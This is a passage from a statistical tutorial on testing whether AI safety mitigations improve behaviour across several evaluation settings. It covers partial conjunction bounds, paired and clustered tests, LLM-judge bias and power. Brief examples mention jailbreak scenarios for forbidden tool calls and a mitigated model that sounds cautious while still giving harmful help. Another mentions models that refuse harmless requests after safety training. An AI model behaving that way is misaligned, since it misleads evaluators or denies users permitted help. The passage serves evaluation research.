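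Setting 3 of mitigation A passes this requirement. Of the groups that contain it, the pair of settings 3 and 6 has the largest p-value from Fisher's function, 0.038. Settings 1 and 2 pass easily. Setting 4 fails because its own p-value is 0.061, and settings 5 and 6 also fail. But Fisher's function gives 0.03 for settings 4 and 5 as a pair, and it also rejects for every larger group that contains both. So, with 95 percent confidence, A improved settings 1, 2 and 3 and at least one of settings 4 and 5. This result is much more informative than "at least four of six", but it assumes that the settings are independent, while Holm's method gives a shorter list without that assumption.

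### The count on language-processing data

Dror and colleagues first checked the bound on simulated data with a known answer. To simulate comparing two equally good algorithms on 100 independent datasets, they drew 100 p-values at random between 0 and 1, and they repeated this 1,000 times. The true number of datasets on which one algorithm beats the other was always zero. They report that counting the p-values below 0.05 overestimated this number in 96.3 percent of the runs, while the Fisher bound did so in 2.1 percent and the Bonferroni bound in 0.1 percent.

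These percentages are probably shares of runs in which the count came to two or more, rather than one or more. With 100 tests the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4 percent, as before, and the chance of at least two is 96.3 percent. For the Bonferroni bound the corresponding chances are 4.9 and 0.1 percent. Fisher's bound should exceed zero in 5 percent of runs. The conclusion survives the correction, because both bounds stay within the promised 5 percent while the simple count is almost always wrong. (Fisher's bound loses this protection when the datasets depend on one another.)

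The same researchers then made real comparisons. One compared three parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, using published results on seven genres of English text. Each parser's score was the share of words it attached to the right word. The researchers calculated a p-value for each genre with a bootstrap test, which redraws sentences from the test set many times to measure how much the difference between two parsers varies.

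The parser Mate beat another parser, SpaCy, in all seven genres, with every p-value below 0.001. The simple count, the Fisher bound and the Bonferroni bound were all seven. The choice of method mattered much more when Mate was compared with Redshift, a parser nearly as good. Mate led in all seven genres, but only by 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points, and just two of the differences were significant. The table shows the results of applying the formulas for each *r* to the seven p-values that Dror and colleagues report.

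| *r* | *r*-th smallest p-value | Genre | Fisher, at least *r* | Bonferroni, at least *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0046 | News magazines | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.0376 | Newswire | 0.004 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.0823 | Web text | 0.012 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.0912 | Telephone conversations | 0.024 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.0969 | Pivot text | 0.045 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.0979 | Broadcast conversations | 0.083 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.1662 | Broadcast news | 0.17 | 0.17 |

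Dror and colleagues report a Fisher bound of five of seven, although only two results are significant. For "at least five", the test discards the four smallest p-values and multiplies the other three (0.0969, 0.0979 and 0.1662), which gives 0.0016. Fisher's formula converts this product into a p-value of 0.045.

The Bonferroni lower bound is one genre, so Holm's procedure lets us name only news magazines. Goeman and Solari's method with Fisher's function would let us add newswire. So there is good evidence that Mate is better in at least five genres, but not enough to name more than two of them.

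The bound of five is also fragile, because 0.045 is close to the threshold. At an alpha of 0.01, Dror and colleagues get a Fisher bound of two and a Bonferroni bound of zero. Printing the p-value for each *r* next to the bound would help readers see how close the count came to being lower or higher.

### How often medical averages rest on one study

The largest application of the test is to reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that collects trials of medical treatments and combines them in meta-analyses. In *Meta-analysis as a simultaneous inference problem*, Panagiotou, Voorhies and colleagues applied the test to all 23,561 Cochrane meta-analyses with a yes-or-no outcome and more than four trials. Half of them had eight trials or fewer.

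In 66 percent of the meta-analyses, the data did not establish an effect in the same direction in at least two trials, and in 75 percent they did not establish one in at least three. Many of these treatments may not work, so the 9,863 meta-analyses with a statistically significant average are more interesting. Of those, 30 percent failed the test for two trials and 46 percent failed it for three. Across all the meta-analyses, the median bound was three trials, and the median ratio of the bound to the number of trials was a third.

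Panagiotou and colleagues describe the 30 percent as cases where one study drives the significance. The evidence in these cases does fall short without that study, but the treatment may still have worked in more than one trial. Suppose a treatment has the same modest effect in eight equally large trials, 0.7 standard errors in each. The average over all eight is typically about 2.0 standard errors above zero, which is just significant. Without the most favourable trial, the average of the other seven is typically only 1.3 standard errors above zero, so the result would usually lose significance even though the treatment works in every trial. The 30 percent therefore includes consistent but weak effects as well as lopsided ones like B's.

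*Quantifying replicability and consistency in systematic reviews* (Jaljuli, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) calls the p-value for "at least two studies" the *r-value*. A small r-value is strong evidence for replication, but the paper likewise warns that a large one should not undermine the credibility of a finding, because it may only reflect low power. A large r-value is a reason to collect more data.

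Both outcomes occur in the earlier paper by Shenhav and colleagues, who computed r-values by repeating each meta-analysis, leaving out each study in turn, and taking the largest p-value. One review combined five trials of trastuzumab, a drug for one type of advanced breast cancer. Only one trial was significant, and barely, but the r-value was 0.035, so the evidence for longer survival did not depend on that trial. Another review found that patients who received several chemotherapy drugs together had a higher risk of their cancer progressing than patients who received them in sequence. The average effect was significant, with a p-value of 0.01, but the r-value was 0.24 because the significant result depended on one trial.

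Shenhav and colleagues examined 21 breast cancer reviews that each had at least one significant main result. In 13 of them, removing a single study made at least one of those results lose significance. The same was true of two of six influenza reviews. Jaljuli and colleagues later analysed 23 breast cancer reviews. Among outcomes analysed with a model that assumes one common effect, they found an effect in at least two studies for 57 of the 70 significant outcomes. Only eight of the 23 reviews met this standard for every significant main outcome.

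These papers differ partly because they use different combining functions. Jaljuli and colleagues used a version of Fisher's method that excludes all p-values above 0.05. This helps when some studies show effects in the wrong direction, but it prevents several weak results from adding up to a strong one. The same function would lower the bound for mitigation A from four to two, and the bound for Mate against Redshift from five to one.

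An average over many studies can still depend on one of them. Jaljuli and colleagues describe a published meta-analysis of 17 studies that remained significant when any single study was left out, except a trial called SYNTAX. The meta-analysis reported these leave-one-out results as confirmation that its finding was solid, but the lower bound on the number of studies with an effect was one of 17.

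Jaljuli and colleagues also note that "at least two" is a stronger statement about four studies than about twenty, and they leave each field to decide how large the bound should be relative to *n*. Safety evaluations have no agreed standard for this. A developer who tests a mitigation in 20 settings should therefore always report both the bound and *n*, since with a bound of two, as many as 18 settings may not have improved.

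### Many mitigations at once

The discussion so far covers a single mitigation. A laboratory that tests 200 candidate mitigations, each at alpha 0.05, could make up to ten false claims on average if every candidate works in only r − 1 settings and has very large effects there. The laboratory could limit the probability of making any false claim, for example by dividing alpha by 200. That is very strict for screening, where a few mistakes among many good leads may be acceptable.

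The usual alternative is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false claims among all claims made. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the *M* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *j* for which the *j*-th p-value is at most *j* × alpha/*M*, and makes the claim for the first *j* candidates. To find mitigations that improve at least three of six settings, a laboratory could compute each candidate's partial conjunction p-value for *r* = 3 and apply this procedure to those p-values.

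If the laboratory wants a count for each candidate instead, it can use a method by Benjamini, Heller and Yekutieli that Bogomolov and Heller set out in their review:

1. Compute a p-value for the global null hypothesis of each candidate.
2. Select candidates by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these p-values.
3. Compute the lower bound for each selected candidate as before, but with alpha multiplied by the share of candidates selected.

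If the results are independent, the expected share of selected candidates whose bound is too high is then at most alpha. Suppose A is one of 200 candidates and 20 pass the selection. The stricter alpha is 0.05 × 20/200, or 0.005. A's Fisher p-values are 0.0004 for "at least two" and 0.008 for "at least three", so its bound drops from four to two. A's results are the same as before, so the drop comes entirely from correcting for the search through 200 candidates.

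Applying a standard correction to partial conjunction p-values is valid but wastes power. *Detecting Replicating Signals using Adaptive Filtering Procedures* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018) explains why for claims about all *n* studies. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 mitigations in two settings to find those that work in both. To keep the chance of any false claim below 5 percent, it divides 0.05 by 1,000 and requires both p-values to be at most 0.00005. A mitigation that does nothing in either setting passes with a probability of 0.00005 squared, so false claims realistically come only from mitigations that work in exactly one setting. If there are 50 of those, the expected number of false claims is at most about 0.0025, a twentieth of what the laboratory was willing to accept.

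AdaFilter, which Wang and colleagues developed, makes use of this slack by dropping candidates that show no sign of even *r* − 1 effects. For each candidate, it computes two numbers from the sorted p-values:

$$F=(n-r+1)\,p_{(r-1)},\qquad S=(n-r+1)\,p_{(r)}$$

*S* is the Bonferroni version of the partial conjunction p-value. *F*, the filter, is the same expression with the next smaller p-value. AdaFilter finds the largest threshold *γ* for which *γ* times the number of candidates with *F* ≤ *γ* is at most alpha. It then makes the claim for every candidate with *S* ≤ *γ*.

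Suppose 100 candidates are tested in two settings, and one works in both while the other 99 work in neither. An ordinary Bonferroni correction would require *S*, here the larger of a candidate's two p-values, to be at most 0.0005. AdaFilter allows a threshold of 0.0125 if no more than four candidates have at least one p-value at or below 0.0125. On average, two or three of the ineffective candidates will meet that condition, along with the effective one, so the threshold will typically be about 25 times more lenient than Bonferroni's.

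The same data can be used to filter candidates and to test them, provided that all the p-values are independent. Wang and colleagues prove that if a candidate's null hypothesis is true and the candidate passes the filter at some threshold, its chance of also passing the final test is no higher than that threshold. This limits the probability of any false claim to alpha.

A second version of AdaFilter controls the false discovery rate. Wang and colleagues tested it in simulations with 10,000 hypotheses, 1 percent of which truly had effects in at least *r* studies, and set a target false discovery rate of 20 percent. When 98 percent of the hypotheses had no effect in any study, AdaFilter found 71 percent of the replicated effects, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with Fisher's function found 33 percent. AdaFilter's actual false discovery rate was 6 percent. In the four muscular dystrophy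 datasets, it identified 32 genes as having an effect in all four, while the standard approach identified two.

In those simulations, AdaFilter controlled its error rate even though hypotheses within a study were correlated. This matters for a laboratory because candidates that share a baseline and a set of prompts will have correlated results. But the studies have to be independent of each other.

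With AdaFilter, whether a mitigation qualifies depends on the results of the other mitigations tested. If another mitigation gets a better result in one setting, it may pass the filter, which makes the threshold stricter for all of them. A mitigation that had qualified may then fail, although its own results are unchanged. The laboratory must also choose *r* in advance. The filter changes with *r*, so a mitigation can qualify for "at least four" settings and fail for "at least three". The laboratory therefore can't find a lower bound on the number of improved settings by trying successive values of *r*.

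The low power of tests for an effect in all *n* settings becomes a bigger problem with many candidates. *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* illustrates this with four simulated studies that all had real effects. A single test had a power of 1.00 for an effect in at least two studies, 0.89 for at least three and 0.37 for all four. With many hypotheses and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the power for all four fell rapidly towards zero but stayed fairly stable for smaller *r*.

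The paper's own method, ParFilter, divides the studies into groups. For each group, it uses the results from the other groups to choose which candidates to test, and it makes a claim only for candidates that pass in every group. It can also use outside information, called covariates, to give more weight to promising candidates. For mitigations, a covariate might be the result of a small preliminary test on separate prompts. The covariate must be unrelated to the p-value of any setting where the mitigation has no effect, or the guarantee fails.

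ParFilter keeps the false discovery rate below its target with any number of candidates, while the proof for the version of AdaFilter that controls this rate holds only as the number grows very large. In simulations of claims about all *n* studies, with 5,000 candidates and a target of 5 percent, AdaFilter was the most powerful method when the covariates were uninformative, but its false discovery rate exceeded the target with five studies. With informative covariates, ParFilter generally found the most. Its advantage was smaller on real data. In three mouse studies of autoimmune disease, it found more than 500 genes with an effect in all three, 34 more than AdaFilter and 11 more than ParFilter without covariates. For claims about fewer than all the studies, AdaFilter did better in the paper's simulations.

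## From prompts and scores to a p-value for each evaluation

The methods so far start from a list of p-values, one for each setting, and their guarantees hold only if each p-value is valid. This means that a useless mitigation gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5 percent of the time. Analysts usually break this rule by treating related responses as independent evidence or by using a judge that makes different mistakes on the two models.

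### What counts as one observation

Suppose an evaluation has 40 scenarios, each worded in ten ways, and the evaluator sends every wording to the model three times. The resulting 1,200 responses are not independent, because different wordings of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, because researchers want to learn about a model's general behaviour rather than its answers to one fixed list. On that view, the independent units are the ones the evaluator sampled separately, which here are the 40 scenarios.

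*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) follows this rule. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on subtly harmful medical advice and measured how their behaviour changed on unrelated questions. One test checked whether a model turns down options that would expand its own resources. It had 30 questions with six paraphrases each, and Kaplan counted 30 independent units, not 180. By the same reasoning, an evaluation with eight questions has only eight units, however many answers the researchers collect.

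Sometimes the right unit of analysis is the training run. Retraining a model with a different random seed gives a somewhat different model, so a claim about a training method needs several runs. When Kaplan trained Llama twice on the same harmful data, the rate of good behaviour on the resources test fell by 30.6 points in one run and 25.3 in the other. Suppose a laboratory trains five pairs of models, with the mitigation applied to one model in each pair, and the mitigated model does better in all five. If the mitigation did nothing, the chance of that would be 1 in 32, or 0.03. With four pairs it would be 1 in 16, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. A laboratory with only one run can still test whether that model improved, but should limit its claim to that model.

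The right baseline depends on the claim being tested. Fine-tuning can change behaviour whatever the training data contain. In an exploratory comparison, Kaplan found that Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 points lower after fine-tuning on *correct* medical advice. A test of whether the content of some safety training helps should therefore use a model given an equal amount of neutral training as its baseline. The old model is the right baseline for showing that the new model is safer than the one it replaces. Both models should run on the same server, since Kaplan's readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

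### Comparing the two models on the same prompts

In a hypothetical evaluation with 400 unrelated prompts, the baseline model misbehaves on 48 (12 percent) and the mitigated model on 24 (6 percent). If each model had answered a separate set of 400 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.0 percentage points. The improvement of 6 points would be about 3.0 standard errors above zero, giving a one-sided p-value of about 0.0015.

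Usually both models answer the same prompts, so the analyst can get a more precise result by comparing the models prompt by prompt. Some prompts are hard for both models and many are easy for both. These differences in difficulty add noise to each model's score, but they cancel in the prompt-by-prompt comparison. The comparison also requires the number of prompts on which both models misbehaved. Suppose it was 16.

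| | Mitigated model misbehaves | Mitigated model behaves well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline misbehaves | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Baseline behaves well | 8 | 344 | 352 |
| Total | 24 | 376 | 400 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the prompts on which the models differ. The mitigation fixed 32 prompts and broke 8. If it made no difference overall, each of these 40 prompts would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a coin. With *b* for the number fixed and *c* for the number broken,

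$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{32-8}{\sqrt{40}}\approx 3.8$$

The one-sided p-value is about 0.00007. When *b* + *c* is small, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Here, the chance of 32 or more heads in 40 tosses is 0.00009. Both p-values are less than a tenth of the unpaired one, which uses the same 800 responses.

The gain from pairing depends on how often the two models misbehave on the same prompts. If both had misbehaved on only 3 prompts, about as many as expected by chance, the mitigation would have fixed 45 prompts and broken 21. The p-value would then be 0.0016, and pairing would have gained nothing. For scores with more than two possible values, such as ratings from 1 to 7, the analyst can subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt and divide the average difference by its standard error. Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in noise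 and recommends it wherever possible.

### Forty templates with ten variants each

Now suppose the 400 prompts come from 40 templates with ten variants each. A template might ask for help forging a document, with each variant naming a different one. If the mitigation fixes one variant, it will probably fix several others, so 32 fixed prompts are weaker evidence than they would be if the prompts were independent.

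The remedy is a *clustered standard error*. Let *d* be the difference between the two models' scores on a prompt, *d̄* the average difference over all *n* prompts, and *c* the template. Miller's formula for paired data is then equivalent to

$$SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_{i,c}-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds up the deviations within one template before squaring the total. Deviations from unrelated variants mostly cancel, but deviations that tend to have the same sign add up and increase the standard error. When every template has the same number of variants, the calculation is almost the same as averaging the differences within each template and treating the 40 averages as the data.

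Clustering multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (*v* − 1)ρ, where *v* is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between variants of the same template. The table applies this formula to the example. The unpaired column assumes that each model answered a different set of 40 templates.

| Correlation between variants | Variance multiplied by | One-sided p, unpaired | One-sided p, paired |
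|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.00007 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the 400 prompts carry as much information as about 143 independent ones. An analyst who ignored the correlation and tested at alpha 0.05 would report an improvement about 16 percent of the time when there was none.

Real evaluations show effects of this size. Kaplan found that correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one, so the variance was about nine times as large. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, the ratio of standard errors was 1.9. On the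 third, RACE-H, it was only 1.1, so clustering doesn't always matter much, but an analyst has to calculate the clustered standard error to find out.

Repeated answers to the same prompt raise the same problem, but they do reduce the noise that comes from a model's answers varying between attempts. In Miller's example, where scores are right or wrong and question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can cut it by at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The right procedure is to average the repeats for each prompt and then compare the models on those averages. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Lowering it changes the behaviour under study and can increase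 the variance between questions.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether six models with access to tools, such as a database of patient records, would make forbidden tool calls. They used seven jailbreak scenarios in each of six fields, phrased each scenario in two ways, and ran each phrasing three times, for a total of 252 interactions per model and condition. One condition added a safety reminder to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), which is a mitigation in the sense used here. They compared conditions with an unpaired z-test on all the interactions, and acknowledged that this understates the standard errors because the three runs share the scenario text and the model.

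To check how much this mattered, Cartagena and Teixeira picked one run at random from each combination, leaving about 84 interactions per model and condition, and repeated the selection with 100 random seeds. Originally, 16 of the 18 comparisons between conditions were significant after a Bonferroni correction. Thirteen of those 16 remained significant, including the effect of the safety reminder in all six models. The other three were the smallest effects.

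The check supports the result for the safety reminder, which raised the share of interactions without a forbidden call by 15 to 42 points. It is less informative about the three lost results, which may be real effects, because discarding two-thirds of the data weakens a test even if the runs are independent. Averaging the three runs would have kept all the data. The check still treats two phrasings of one scenario as independent, so clustering by scenario, with 42 units, would be safer. Every scenario ran under every condition, so a paired test could have recovered some of the lost power.

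### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the example has assumed that every response is scored correctly. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of good responses and misses a share *g* of bad ones. If a model truly misbehaves at rate *p*, the measured rate is

$$\tilde p=(1-g)\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

If *f* and *g* are the same for both models, the measured improvement is the true improvement multiplied by 1 − *f* − *g*. With *f* at 5 percent and *g* at 10 percent, the true rates of 12 and 6 percent become measured rates of 15.2 and 10.1 percent. The improvement shrinks from 6 points to 5.1, and the unpaired p-value rises from 0.0015 to about 0.015. Such a judge reduces power, but the p-value remains valid because equal true rates still give equal measured rates.

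The p-value becomes misleading when the judge's errors differ between the models. Suppose both models misbehave on 12 percent of prompts, and the judge never flags a good response. It misses 10 percent of the baseline's bad responses but half of the mitigated model's, perhaps because the mitigation taught the model to sound cautious while still giving harmful help. The measured rates are then 10.8 and 6 percent. With 400 prompts for each model, the unpaired p-value is typically about 0.007, even though the mitigation has not reduced misbehavior. With 4,000 prompts it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. As Schultzberg (2026) notes in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, adding tasks makes a biased estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

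There is good reason to expect this from safety training. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, added an apology to the beginning of responses to safety-related prompts and asked 11 language models whether the original or the edited version was safer. Nothing else in the responses changed, so the correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the version with the apology, and most of the other judges also strongly preferred it, though Command R tended to prefer the original. When the judges compared responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 points. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and they were choosing between pairs rather than scoring single responses, so the figures don't carry over directly to current evaluations. But training a model to refuse will often make it apologise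 more, and adding apologies changed these judges' verdicts.

High overall accuracy does not rule out the problem. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a treatment with a true effect of 1.0 on the logistic regression scale. Labels from an annotator with random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were more accurate overall, but each missed adverse events in only one of the two groups, and their labels gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

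Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a case in real data. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer checked whether each answer made an unsupported claim. The scorer seemed reliable, with an overall F₁ score of 0.92 (F₁ is a common measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1). By its labels, models made unsupported claims 9.3 percentage points more often after a follow-up that expressed confidence in their knowledge than after a neutral one. When a separate language model relabelled the same 300 pairs of responses, the difference was 2.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from −3.2 to 7.8. The second rater can also be wrong, but a finding that depends this much on the scorer is not safe to report. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both raters.

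Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge scores a model before and after a change, provided that the biases are the same both times. The main difficulty is that the change may also alter the biases. Kaplan's evidence is that two samples from one model show no difference on average, but both samples share the same style, so the comparison can't show whether a judge reacts to a change in style.

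It is possible to correct measured rates if one knows how often the judge is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's error rates on a set of responses with human labels and then solves the equation above for the true rate:

$$\hat p=\frac{\tilde p-f}{1-f-g}$$

This works for comparing two models only if the analyst estimates *f* and *g* separately for each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from a biology test on which Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates, the interval included zero but ran from −64 to +53 points. A different correction method, also calibrated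 separately for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap at 14.9 points. Crayton likewise found that a correction based on 48 labelled responses per condition was too imprecise to use.

The most useful precaution is probably to have people label a random sample of responses from both models to the same prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. Checking only the prompts on which the judge scored the models differently would miss cases where the baseline's response was good, the mitigated model's was bad, and the judge scored both as good. An analyst can also calculate how inaccurate the judge would have to be for the improvement to stop being significant. In the unpaired version of the example, if the judge caught every bad response from the baseline, it would have to miss about 29 percent of those from the mitigated model. Labels from a modest sample may be enough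 to show whether that is plausible.

Rules written in code avoid some of these problems, but not all. Cartagena and Teixeira detected forbidden tool calls with fixed rules, then ran the same rules on legitimate requests to see how often they raised a false alarm. The rate was 1.8 percent under the neutral system prompt and 1.9 percent with the safety reminder, so false alarms can hardly explain the reminder's effect. It was 7.7 percent under a prompt that encouraged tool use, so comparisons with that condition need more care. (If several evaluations use the same judge, its bias can affect all of their p-values at once.)

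### When the baseline already behaves well

An evaluation can't show a significant improvement if the baseline rarely fails. Suppose the baseline fails on 4 of 400 prompts, and the mitigation fixes all four without causing any new failures. This is the best possible result, yet the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1 in 16, or 0.06. The baseline must fail on at least five prompts for the evaluation to pass at alpha 0.05. If the baseline never fails, the p-value is 1 whatever the mitigation does.

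Such an evaluation also weakens the combined test. If we add a seventh setting with a p-value of 1 to mitigation A's six, Fisher's p-value for "at least four" rises from 0.044 to 0.11, and the lower bound falls from four of six to three of seven. A developer might reasonably want to leave the setting out, but should not decide this by looking at the baseline results that will go into the test. The baseline does badly on some evaluations partly through bad luck, and even an unchanged model would tend to do better on those the second time. Keeping only the evaluations on which the baseline did badly would therefore create false improvements. Choosing the settings from a separate trial run of the baseline, on different prompts, avoids this.

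Choosing evaluations that leave room for improvement is better still. Kaplan recommends writing questions so that the model's initial score is at neither end of the scale. In that study, Qwen gave the desired answer on the resources test about 95 percent of the time when it reasoned before answering and about 85 percent when it didn't. With reasoning on, a version of Qwen trained on data that was three-quarters harmful looked no different from one trained on correct advice, but with reasoning off it scored 30 points lower. The ceiling can explain only part of this, since it could hide a difference of much less than 30 points. A mitigation that repaired the damage would show almost no benefit with reasoning on, so it makes sense to test a reasoning model both ways.

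### Requiring a minimum improvement

With enough prompts, an improvement of a tenth of a point can have a very small p-value. If that is too little to matter, the analyst can change the component null hypothesis from "no improvement" to "an improvement of at most *d* points", and then test

$$z=\frac{\text{measured improvement}-d}{SE}$$

McNemar's formula no longer applies, because it tests only whether the mitigation fixes more prompts than it breaks. The analyst instead uses the standard error of the paired difference, which is about 1.55 points for the 400 unrelated prompts. The measured improvement of 6 points gives a p-value of 0.005 for *d* = 2, 0.03 for *d* = 3 and 0.10 for *d* = 4. If the prompts come from 40 templates, with a correlation of 0.2 between prompts from the same template, even *d* = 2 gives 0.06.

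The combining step stays the same, but the claim becomes "an improvement of more than *d* points in at least *r* of *n* settings", which can be much harder to establish. With *d* = 1 in every setting, the Fisher bound for mitigation A falls from four settings to two.

The threshold can differ between settings. Bogomolov and Heller define the null hypothesis with a separate threshold for each study, which helps when studies measure outcomes on different scales. A drop of two percentage points may be trivial where the baseline fails half the time but very large where it fails 3 percent of the time. A developer might therefore prefer to fix a relative threshold in advance, such as a 25 percent reduction in the baseline's failures.

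Requiring a minimum improvement can also protect against a biased judge. If labelled samples show that the judge favours the mitigated model by at most 2 points, then evidence that the *measured* improvement exceeds 2 points is evidence of some true improvement.

### How many prompts are enough

The smallest improvement that an evaluation can reliably detect is a fixed multiple of its standard error. For a one-sided test at alpha 0.05 with 80 percent power, the multiple is about 2.5. The number of independent prompts needed to detect an improvement of δ is therefore

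$$n\approx\frac{6.2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of the difference between the two models on a single prompt. In the example, σ² is about 0.096, so detecting an improvement of 6 points takes about 166 unrelated prompts. Halving δ roughly quadruples the number. Miller uses a two-sided version, which needs somewhat more data, and estimates that a typical evaluation needs about 1,000 questions to detect a difference of 3 points. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language-model evaluations, can do these calculations.

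With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.2, clustering raises the number of prompts needed from 166 to about 460, or 46 templates. The evaluation with 40 templates so has only about 75 percent power to detect an improvement of 6 points. Writing more variants would help little, because going from ten per template to a hundred would reduce the variance by about a quarter, while doubling the number of templates would halve it.

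Many safety tests are too small to detect modest changes. Kaplan's test of harmful requests had 35 questions, and the smallest change it could detect was 11 to 23 points. Cartagena and Teixeira put the limit of their own test at 10 to 13 points. Changes in rare behaviours are even harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent responses from each model. In Kaplan's comparisons on the resources test, the judge's inconsistency accounted for 2 to 16 percent of the noise, and most of the rest came from the randomness of the models' own answers, so a better judge is often not the best way to gain precision.

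Power of 80 percent is a common target for a single evaluation, but power falls sharply if every setting has to pass, as with mitigation A. Six independent tests with 80 percent power each will all detect a real improvement only 26 percent of the time (0.8⁶). For an 80 percent chance that all six succeed, each test needs about 96 percent power, which takes nearly twice as many prompts per evaluation.

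## Settings where the mitigation makes behaviour worse

A claim that a mitigation improved behaviour in at least four of six settings doesn't rule out that it had no effect in the other two, or made behaviour worse there. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may start refusing harmless ones too.

Mitigation C is an invented example, measured with the same standard error of 2 points as A and B. It improves behaviour by 8 points in each of settings 1 to 4 and worsens it by 6 points in each of settings 5 and 6. Both declines are three standard errors below zero, so they are unlikely to be noise. Neither the partial conjunction test nor the average shows them. Fisher's function gives C a p-value of 0.002 for "at least four of six", compared with 0.044 for A, and A and C both get a lower bound of four. C's average improvement is 3.3 points, about four standard errors above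 zero.

The claim about C is true, and the test correctly supports it. The two declines barely affect Fisher's function, but they change Stouffer's enough to lower the bound for C to two. That bound understates how many settings improved, and a reader who sees only the bound can't tell whether it reflects harm or weak evidence, so harm needs a separate test.

### A comparison that ignored direction

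The language-processing study by Dror and colleagues contains a real example of the error that can occur when an analyst loses track of direction. One comparison tests two systems for part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on) in 23 languages. MIMICK predicts a representation for each unfamiliar word from its letters, while CHAR→TAG trains a character-level network together with the tagger. The preprint reports a Fisher bound of 16, meaning that MIMICK is better in at least 16 of the 23 languages, but in the preprint's table MIMICK has the higher accuracy in only 13.

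The columns of that table are not swapped. The scores match those that Pinter, Guthrie and Eisenstein published in *Mimicking Word Embeddings using Subword RNNs* (2017). They introduced MIMICK in that paper and say only that it does better than CHAR→TAG "in several languages".

The printed p-values cause the problem. In Basque, CHAR→TAG scores 86.0 percent and MIMICK 84.4 percent, yet the printed p-value is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. A one-sided test for an advantage of MIMICK would have given a value very close to 1. All 23 printed p-values are below 0.5, as they would be if each test were one-sided in favour of whichever system scored higher. If so, the correct p-value for MIMICK is 1 minus the printed one in each of the ten languages where it scored lower. The table shows the results after this correction, and also the results when CHAR→TAG is tested for an advantage.

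| | Printed p-values | MIMICK better | CHAR→TAG better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher bound, of 23 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Languages named by Holm's procedure | Basque, Chinese, Czech, Hungarian, Indonesian, Tamil | Chinese, Czech, Hungarian | Basque, Indonesian, Tamil |

For MIMICK, the corrected Fisher p-value is 0.02 for "at least three" languages and 0.35 for "at least four". If the printed p-values are two-sided instead, the bound is four languages in each direction. Either way, the data do not support an advantage in 16 languages. Each system is clearly better in a few languages. The six languages that the preprint lists as wins for MIMICK are three wins for each system.

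The same paper has a smaller error of this kind in its comparison of two sets of word representations, word2vec and GloVe, on 12 datasets. It counts six datasets in favour of word2vec, but GloVe scored higher on one of them, YP-130. Correcting this lowers the Bonferroni bound from six to five. The parser comparisons are unaffected because Mate led in every genre.

Comparing the bound with the number of settings that had a favourable measured result can catch such errors. A bound from any of the four combining functions cannot exceed that number, because the p-values left to combine would then all be 0.5 or higher. A bound of 16 with only 13 favourable results must therefore be a mistake.

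### Testing both directions

Sometimes the analyst has no direction in mind beforehand. Djordjilović, Sofer and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Directional replicability*, consider the claim that at least *r* of *n* effects have the same sign, whichever sign it is. With *n*⁺ for the number of settings that truly improved and *n*⁻ for the number that truly got worse, the null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\; n^+<r\ \text{ and }\ n^-<r$$

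Rejecting the partial conjunction null hypothesis when *r* < *n* does not show that all the effects are in the same direction. If a mitigation improves behaviour in three of four settings and worsens it in the fourth, the claim that it works in at least three settings (*r* = 3) is still true.

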